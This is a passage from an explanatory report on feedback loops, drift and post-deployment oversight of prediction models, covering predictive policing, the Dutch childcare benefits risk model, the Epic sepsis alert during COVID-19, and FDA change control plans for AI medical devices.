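| 20 | 141 | 859 | 14 | 95 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

If patrols should match crime, B's correct share is 11/21, or 52.4%. The system reaches that share in round 2 and then overshoots, because B's count reflects its extra patrols as well as its slightly higher crime. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% after every round. Someone who looked only at the crime counts in round 20 would conclude that B was almost seven times as dangerous as A.

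The correction is to divide each district's findings by its share of patrols, the same weighting that Eva's designers used in their evaluation. In round 10, A's 30 crimes came from 29.8% of the patrols, which gives about 100. B's 77 came from 70.2%, which gives about 110. The ratio is 10 to 11 again, so the next round would return to the correct split. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records at random. If 90% of patrols go to A, their method drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. As in Greece, both methods still need enough exploration to give every district some patrols.

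The researchers tested the correction on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For one pair of districts, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier district, but without the correction, an urn model that gave old findings less and less weight eventually sent all patrols there. The researchers also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial policing program, with patrols following its predictions, which varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct share. With the correction, both systems moved towards the correct share, although PredPol's results remained noisy.

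#### Assumptions and a defence

The urn model leaves out a great deal, since it has only one officer and two districts and records only the number of crimes. It also assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues concede that their correction might fail when reporting is uneven, and they cite considerable evidence that it is.

Training predictive policing software on crimes that victims report, such as burglaries, can reduce the feedback loop, because victims can report crimes wherever the patrols are. If the system uses only these reports and residents report crime accurately, the loop disappears. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives A 46.4% of the patrols in the example, close to the correct 47.6%. But if B's crime rate were 20%, A would get 26.8% instead of 33.3%. Reports therefore help most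 when the districts have similar crime rates, which is also when targeting patrols is least useful. They would also help less if more patrols in a district led its residents to report more crime.

#### How far the urn resembles the Dutch model

The benefits model was less prone to this runaway effect because it learned from correct claims as well as incorrect ones. If two groups both make errors in 10% of their claims, and staff review 1,000 claims from the first group and 50 from the second, they would find 100 errors in the first and 5 in the second. A system that counts errors would rate the first group as 20 times as risky, while one that compares error rates would calculate 10% for both. This also explains how the nationality indicator could lose its weight while staff kept reviewing many claims from foreigners.

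Comparing error rates does not help when the reviewed claims differ from the rest. If staff see only a group's highest-scoring claims, they learn little about the error rate of the group as a whole. Reviewing randomly selected claims can correct for this, but only if there are enough of them, and the 2021 letter does not give their number.

Wrong labels are harder to fix. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën admitted that the office wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or when staff did not record them properly. If such a case entered the training data as an incorrect claim, the model learned to flag similar parents. Random selection would not have helped, because the same officials applied the same rules to randomly selected claims. When the office began work on a replacement in 2020, it considered reusing the old examples undesirable.

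### Who could report an error

Parents could object to a decision, but they did not know that a model had selected them, or why. When they asked which document was missing or what was wrong with their claim, the tax administration often did not answer. Reviewers could approve a correct claim, which gave the model a useful label, but they could not see that nationality had contributed to the score. Only outside bodies were left to catch such problems, and the authorities took years to act on those bodies' doubts.

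| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The deputy national ombudsman questions the nationality indicator, then accepts that the rules are not discriminatory in design but warns that they could be in effect |
| April 2017 | The data protection authority receives a tip-off about the use of nationality |
| July 2017 | The tax administration tells the authority that it does not use nationality to select parents for extra checks |
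| August 2017 | The national ombudsman criticises the office's disproportionately harsh treatment of parents |
| October 2018 | The office removes the indicator from the childcare model because it no longer predicts errors |
| April 2019 | The director of the benefits office tells the authority that the 2017 statement was wrong or incomplete |
| July 2020 | The authority publishes its findings, and the office formally abandons the model |

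The false statement of 2017 went uncorrected for 21 months. By the time the authority ruled the indicator unlawful, the office had run the childcare model without it for more than a year and had then stopped using the model. The authority could not independently confirm when the office had first used the indicator, because nobody had documented the training runs before March 2016.

While the model was in use, the office evaluated how well the software worked, how staff handled the cases and what the reviews yielded. By its own later account, it did not reflect enough on the model's purpose or overall results until the end of 2019. Such reflection is the deeper examination that O'Reilly listed as his fourth condition. It would have required someone to ask why the thousand highest scores contained so many single parents with family incomes below €20,000.

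Successful appeals could also have supplied corrected labels, but the ministry does not mention objections as a source in its account of the training examples. The office excluded claims from review when a check would have interfered with a pending objection or complaint. In November 2019, the office stopped running the model and moved its reviewers to objections and complaints because that backlog had grown so much.

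### Compensation and new rules

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that sum or more, according to Amnesty International. A flat payment spares parents from proving each loss before they get any money. Amnesty objected that the scheme did not assess people individually and offered nothing for the discrimination.

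Separate proceedings dealt with discrimination. The data protection authority fined the finance minister in 2021. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights opened its own investigation after several dozen complaints early that year, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In April 2022 the government was still examining whether to compensate people for having been selected by the model.

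Amnesty International wants the government to ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people. By 2021, the government had developed a voluntary human rights impact assessment for algorithms and a voluntary guide to avoiding discrimination, and several public bodies were testing an algorithm register. The benefits office said in November 2021 that it no longer used any self-learning models.

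The office proposed replacing the model with fixed warning signs, such as a claimant changing the stated rent three times in quick succession. The reviewer would know why the system had selected a claim and would tell the claimant. The office tried this on 500 rent benefit claims in 2021. Claimants can contest a fixed rule more easily than a changing score, but the rule will not improve unless staff notice its mistakes and rewrite it.

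The scrutiny later spread to other software. In February 2025, outside investigators reported on the Risk Analysis Model, a tax administration tool that had combined tax and debt records with people's first and second nationalities.

Dutch authorities have also had to determine when using a selection tool counts as automated decision-making. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held that the article did not cover the risk model, because an official reviewed every selected claim. But a high score could delay a family's money before an official opened the file. In April 2024 the government asked the authority how the article applies to the automated selection of tax returns and benefit claims. The authority replied that October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde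 selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

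## A hospital sepsis alarm during COVID-19

Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital dealt with alerts from a sepsis model every day, so they could more easily notice its errors than the officials who reviewed Dutch benefit claims without ever seeing their model's scores. When the alerts multiplied in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the nurses complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

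The Epic Sepsis Model is made by Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software. Its first version did not learn in use. It applied the same weights before and during the pandemic, so any recovery had to come from people. Retraining can damage a medical alarm that works, because the treatment that follows an alert changes the outcomes from which the next version learns.

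### How the model scored patients

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that can make organs fail. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Doctors can miss sepsis because common signs such as fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count also occur in other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

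Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Every 15 minutes it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The Michigan hospital sent an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to Karandeep Singh in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the university's health policy institute, IHPI. Singh headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee and co-wrote several of the studies below.

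If the scores were accurate, about 16 of every 17 patients exactly at that threshold would not develop sepsis in the next six hours. A low threshold makes sense when a missed case can kill, but only if staff have time for the false alarms. If they don't, the excess alerts cause alert fatigue, and staff stop responding properly even to the correct ones.

### Twenty-four hospitals in spring 2020

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 and aligned the weeks to each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

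| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

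Sepsis alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35% between the week three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and the week three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery to make room for COVID-19 patients.

Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. It acted on reports from nurses, and nobody measured alert fatigue itself. Singh recalled that the number of alerts had felt "untenable" to the nurses.

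A count of alerts could have given the same signal earlier, since it needs no labels. In every week before the first case, the share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10%. If Michigan's figures were close to the average, a rule that triggered a review at 12% would have done so in the week that began on day 14, about a week before Michigan's pause. But the hospital could not have learned from the count whether the extra alerts were wrong.

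### A failing model or sicker patients?

The cancelled operations explain part of the rise. Patients who come in for planned surgery are usually less ill than the rest, so without them the remaining patients are sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would be spread over 6,634 patients instead of 10,159, and the share would rise from 9% to 14%.

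That still leaves more than half of the rise to 21% unexplained, and it accounts for none of the 410 additional alerts a day. Those had to come from patients who scored higher than the hospitals' usual patients. COVID-19 patients were an obvious source, as more than a quarter of those hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

If those patients were as likely to develop sepsis as their scores implied, this was an input shift, and the model was still right. If the coronavirus caused fever and abnormal blood tests in people who were less likely to develop sepsis than earlier patients with the same signs, it was drift, and the model was failing. Telling the two apart would require comparing the share of alerted patients who developed sepsis before and during the pandemic. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, so their counts fit both explanations.

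The explanations may also overlap. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very ill people. So an influx of sicker patients could itself have made the model less accurate. This evidence is indirect because the study compared different hospitals, not the same hospital before and after the shock.

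Pausing the alerts was defensible even if they were accurate. An alert is of little use if nobody is free to respond. Hospitals had also designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so an alert could have led staff to follow the wrong procedure for a COVID-19 patient.

### How well the model worked before the pandemic

Researchers usually grade such models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and five patients without it score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The 9 is higher than all five scores of the patients without sepsis and the 4 is higher than three of them, so the patient with sepsis scores higher in 8 of the 10 possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives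 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the patients' scores, so if the pandemic had doubled every score, the AUC would have stayed the same while the number of alerts rose sharply.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and at a threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

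In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply. The company called the setup hypothetical and said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

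The point about thresholds is weaker than it sounds. Michigan did use a threshold of 6 on its wards, but that missed 67% of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. A different threshold could not have improved the AUC either, because the AUC takes every threshold into account. Flagging the 183 patients was a real benefit, since they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, but they amount to one in every 38 alerts.

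Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But he objected that a model trained this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, so it can't help much with the cases they miss.

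#### Predictions made before treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this concern on about 77,000 adults hospitalised at Michigan. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives the results for three sets of predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, including those made after treatment began | 0.87 |
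| Only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

When the researchers kept only predictions made before treatment, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably because the model used information such as antibiotic orders. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at two o'clock, the patient's score can rise at a quarter past two. The prediction counts as correct if the patient turns out to have sepsis, even though the doctor already suspected an infection. If the model was no better in April 2020, Michigan lost little early warning by pausing it.

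### Why retraining can spoil a working alarm

A model that gave real early warning would have a different problem. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have low blood pressure. Without an alarm, 10 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80 deteriorate. A model trained on these records estimates the risk of deterioration at 50% with low blood pressure and 5% without. The hospital sends an alert whenever the estimated risk is above 20%, so staff treat all 20 patients with low blood pressure, and the treatment saves 9 of the 10 who would have deteriorated.

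| Patients who deteriorate | No alarm | Alarm in use | After retraining on treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with low blood pressure | 10 (50%) | 1 (5%) | 10 (50%) |
| 80 without it | 4 (5%) | 4 (5%) | 4 (5%) |
| All 100 | 14 | 5 | 14 |

In records from when the alarm was in use, low blood pressure looks harmless. A model retrained on those records rates everyone's risk at 5% and sends no alerts. If staff rely on the alerts, nine more patients in every hundred deteriorate. The next retraining would then link low blood pressure to deterioration again, so successive versions could alternate between good and useless.

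Unlike the bank, which gets no label for a declined purchase, the hospital gets a label for every patient. But that label records what happened after treatment, and training the model requires knowing what would have happened without it.

Ordinary monitoring makes the problem worse. In the example, the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.50 once staff act on the alerts, although the model still ranks patients as before. A hospital that retrained whenever the AUC dropped would replace the alarm because it had helped staff prevent deterioration. Running the new model silently alongside the old one would not reveal the mistake, because both would be scored on patients whom staff had already treated. A canary test that used the new model for one patient in five could reveal it, but about two of the four patients with low blood pressure in that group would deteriorate first.

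#### The simulation by Vaid and colleagues

Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the problem with 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The researchers assumed that staff acted on the predictions and prevented some of the outcomes, then measured how later models performed. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* describes the design.

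They fixed sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model flags, at 90%. For the first two scenarios, they compared specificity, the share of unaffected patients that the model does not flag.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a death model, then retrains it once | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| Hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a new death model | Specificity of the death model falls by 8% to 15% |
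| Hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If the specificity losses are percentage points, one retraining would add between 81 and 351 false alarms in a unit where 900 of 1,000 patients survive, and the alarm would still find the same 90 deaths.

The second scenario matters for any hospital with more than one model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records used to build the death model are misleading before any death model has been used. The team that builds it may not know that the kidney model exists.

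These results depend on assumptions about how often staff follow a prediction and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data. It shows that retraining can do serious damage, but not how often it has done so in real hospitals.

Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted, then tested it on data from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months gave no further improvement, with an AUC of 0.892. The model without retraining performed worst between 2020 and 2022. Hospitals can use these forecasts to plan beds, which does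 not normally prevent the predicted admissions, so newer records are safer to learn from than they would be if acting on a prediction changed the outcome.

### Recording who was treated because of an alert

Vaid recommended that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whose care a prediction has influenced. Without such records, nobody can distinguish patients the alarm saved from patients who were never in danger.

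However, the records do not show how to handle these patients when training a new model. If the hospital in the example used only patients who had not triggered an alert, it would lose all 20 patients with low blood pressure, and the new model could learn nothing about them. It could instead use records from before the alarm was introduced, but those get older every year and would not reflect any real drift since then.

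Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) discuss several other remedies in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. The most reliable is to withhold alerts from a random sample of patients, which is a form of exploration. If alerts were withheld from one in ten of 1,000 patients like those in the example, 20 patients with low blood pressure would get no alert. Ten of them would deteriorate instead of one, unless doctors spotted the danger themselves. Exploration also had a drawback at Greece's border, where Eva used some tests for learning, but a hospital would be withholding a warning from patients in its care. This becomes harder to defend once the alarm is part of normal treatment.

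Tracking deaths or other outcomes avoids that problem, but the results are hard to interpret. Deaths may stay level because the model is bad, because staff are ignoring it, or because no effective treatment exists. If deaths fall, the cause may be a change of season rather than the model.

A third option is to include treatment among the model's inputs. This can backfire because doctors mostly treat the sickest patients. The model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger and raise its risk estimate for patients whom the treatment is about to save.

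Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation that estimates how the model would have performed if nobody had acted on it. It starts with the alarm's effect on the outcome:

effect of alarm = (effect of treatment × share treated, with the alarm) − (effect of treatment × share treated, before the alarm).

In the example, staff treated nobody before the alarm and 20% of patients afterwards, and treatment cut the risk of those treated by 45 percentage points. The effect of the alarm is −0.45 × 0.20 = −0.09, or nine fewer deteriorations per 100 patients. The corrected share of alerts that were right is then

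observed share − effect of alarm/share of patients alerted = 0.05 + 0.09/0.20 = 0.50,

which is the true figure from before the alarm.

The calculation worked well in the team's simulations, where the uncorrected figure for correct alerts was off by about 65% after the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points. But the calculation depends on knowing how much the treatment helps. If the hospital believed that treatment cut the risk by 25 points instead of 45, it would get 30% instead of 50%. Estimating this effect from hospital records requires assuming that nothing unrecorded influenced both who got treated and who deteriorated, which nobody can test. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not work as it stands for the Epic model, which makes one every 15 minutes.

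### Epic's locally fitted version

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, the decision-tree method that Eva's designers rejected as unstable. Each health system can fit the model to its own past patients before it goes live, which adapts it to that system but does not correct it over time. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

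*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The improvement is large, and the new version was better at every site. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. This supports Epic's earlier argument that hospitals have to tune the model locally. The alert burden is still heavy, because at those thresholds staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next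 12 hours.

All four systems had used the first version to trigger alerts, so the past records they used to fit the second version may include patients whom staff treated because of an alert, as in Vaid's scenarios. The first version gave poor early warning, which probably limited the damage.

Alerts can also distort the figures in the other direction. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help make itself look correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

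Dutta and colleagues ran the new model silently at Mass General Brigham in Boston for almost six months in 2024, so that it could not influence care. On 198,494 encounters it had an AUC of 0.89. At the best-balanced threshold it caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. But it flagged about one encounter in five, and staff would have had to assess almost nine flagged patients to find one case.

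Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test on which the first version had done poorly. The AUC did not drop when they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. They conclude that performance did not decline significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.75, although a measure of the model's precision rose as the AUC fell.

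Even a good AUC can give a misleading picture of what staff experience. Most studies use each patient's highest score before sepsis, but nurses see scores all day. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the second version's AUC both ways on 31,951 hospitalisations. It was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction.

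### How hospitals monitor their models

Many hospitals do little monitoring. Wong and colleagues (2026) write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, claims that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment, and that funding for this work is rare and legal requirements for it are even rarer. It gives no count to support the claim. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models in clinical use, found signs that many had no plan for updates.

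There are exceptions. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* reports monthly performance figures for two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which predict readmissions and suicidal behaviour. For readmissions, the researchers divided the number observed by the number predicted, so 120 readmissions against a forecast of 100 would give 1.2. They warn that the hospital may not learn about patients who are readmitted elsewhere, which would make the ratio too low. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model's AUC week by week during the silent trial and found no drift.

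*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample monitoring plan with numerical limits. Under this plan, the hospital reviews the model every quarter and validates it again if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the outcome changes by more than 10%. Such limits are much better than none, but a quarterly review would have been too slow for spring 2020, when the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in three weeks. The alarm in the 100-patient example would also have fallen below the AUC limit, even though it was working. Validating it again on the same patients would produce the same wrong result, unless the hospital had recorded which patients its staff treated because of an alert.

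## Rules for medical devices that change after approval

Even when monitoring shows that a medical model needs retraining, the manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to release the new version. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This approach works better for devices like hip implants than for software that is meant to improve with new data.

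Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. On every route, a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires another submission.

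Suppose a retrained alarm would spare a hospital's nurses 50 false alarms a day, but the submission takes six months. In that time, the nurses would handle about 9,000 false alarms that the new version would have avoided. But the new version might miss patients whom the old one caught, so the regulator has good reason to want evidence first.

The American solution is the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. When a manufacturer submits a device to the FDA, it includes a plan that describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission.

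### From the 2019 proposal to the 2025 guidance

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, developers would be accountable for how their systems performed in real use, and changing a system's intended use would still restart the approval process.

Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the section, which is not limited to software, a change to a device needs no new submission if it is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements and notification if the device does not work as intended.

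Section 515C also limits how far devices can move away from what the FDA has reviewed. To show that its device is equivalent to company A's, company B must compare it with the version that the FDA authorised, not one that A changed later under its plan. Otherwise, B could get its device onto the market by comparing it with software that no regulator had examined.

The FDA published its detailed advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. The revision seems to have changed little of substance. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), an industry newsletter, reports only that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three-part plan and six example devices as in the 2024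 edition.

The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, that plans are optional. But a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan risks legal action, because its device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under the law.

### The three parts of a plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a model detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity.

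#### Planned modifications

The first part of the plan describes each change and the performance it must achieve. For the alarm, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The manufacturer also specifies how often it expects to update the software and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes.

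The example uses letters instead of numbers for the sensitivity targets. Suppose the original device catches 90% of cases and the margin is three percentage points, so the manufacturer must show that the new version catches more than 87%. If the new version catches 895 of 1,000 test cases, its sensitivity is 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.6% to 91.4%, and it passes because the whole interval is above 87%. Catching 179 of 200 gives the same sensitivity, but the interval runs from about 85% to 94%, so the new version fails. A manufacturer that wants a narrow margin therefore needs a lot of test data.

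Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each update only had to come within three points of the version before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The FDA wants manufacturers to test against the latest version as well, so that an update does not undo earlier improvements.

#### The modification protocol

The second part explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

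- **Data management:** how the manufacturer will collect data that represent the device's patients, and keep the test data away from the people who develop the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance.
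- **Update procedures:** how the manufacturer will install the new version, check that critical functions such as alarms still work, inform users and monitor the results.

These components don't address a problem that arises when alarms work. As the sepsis example showed, treatment after an alarm can make a dangerous sign look harmless in later records. Under the guidance, manufacturers explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the test reflects current patients and care. But none of the dozens of questions it lists for them to consider deals directly with outcomes that the device itself has changed. A manufacturer could follow the advice on newer data and still train the next version on misleading labels.

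#### The impact assessment

In the third part, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol address them. The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The alarm model might reduce false alarms by becoming less sensitive for a small group of patients. If 5% of cases occur in that group and sensitivity there falls from 90% to 60%, overall sensitivity falls by only 1.5 points. The new version could still pass the main test, so the protocol would need a separate test for the group.

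### Which changes need a new submission

A plan can cover improvements in performance, new sources of input, and some changes for particular groups of patients. The device must keep its intended use and, in general, the medical conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it. The FDA gives examples of changes that a plan can and cannot cover.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
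|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Retrain to reduce false alarms | Claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Add smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Add heat-sensing cameras, or offer the software to patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retrain for patients with a particular condition | Do the same retraining, but use a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube checker | Improve sensitivity and add X-ray machines | Detect collapsed lungs as well |

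The alarm's manufacturer discovers the predictive ability by accident when it retrains the model to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity doesn't improve, but the new version can recognise instability before it starts. Earlier warning could be very valuable to patients, but the manufacturer can't advertise it under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions of a future state.

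In the ventilator example, the plan covers the retraining, but the manufacturer has to test the retrained device against a different reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer in each case. The FDA requires a new submission because this departure from the plan could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

### Automatic updates

Updates can be manual, with a person reviewing or approving them, or automatic, with the software making the change itself. The FDA also calls automatic updating "continuous learning". The agency is willing to consider plans that include automatic updates, but warns that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. For example, a plan might let an alarm adjust its threshold within a fixed range but not add new inputs.

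The acceptance test is harder to apply when updates are frequent. Suppose a device retrains every night and a useless update has a 5% chance of passing. If all of a year's updates were useless, about 18 would still pass. Reusing the same test cases every night would also gradually tune the model to those cases. The FDA wants manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this bias. One solution is a steady supply of new test cases, but then the delay in getting labels limits how quickly the device can learn.

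In practice, devices are "generally locked" after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release. That allows for exceptions, but neither the FDA's guidance nor the Congressional Research Service's overview names an authorised device that learns continuously in use.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a locked device, so its model stays fixed until the developers update it under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update, in which the developers retrained the model and kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of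 patients.

### When an update fails its test

If an update fails its acceptance test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the update. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance applies this rule only to "unresolvable" failures. If an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged test file, the manufacturer may repeat the test.

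This exception is reasonable, but it could be abused. An update with a 5% chance of passing by luck has almost a 10% chance over two independent attempts. The FDA does not review changes made under a plan before their release, so the manufacturer's own quality staff have to judge whether a second attempt is justified.

When an update fails its acceptance test, keeping the old version is safe if the update was meant to improve a device that already worked well. It is less safe if the manufacturer retrained the model because the old version had begun to fail, since the test can only block a worse replacement and the failing version stays in use.

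A bad update can also pass its test and fail later in hospitals. For this situation, the 2024 guidance includes a question about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for rollback, "if applicable". It also recommends a strategy for unexpected performance problems, but does not specify how large a fall in performance should trigger a response or how quickly the manufacturer must act.

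### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023.

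Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in each plan: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. They found all four for 72% of the plans. The other plans may also have had all four, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from public summaries.

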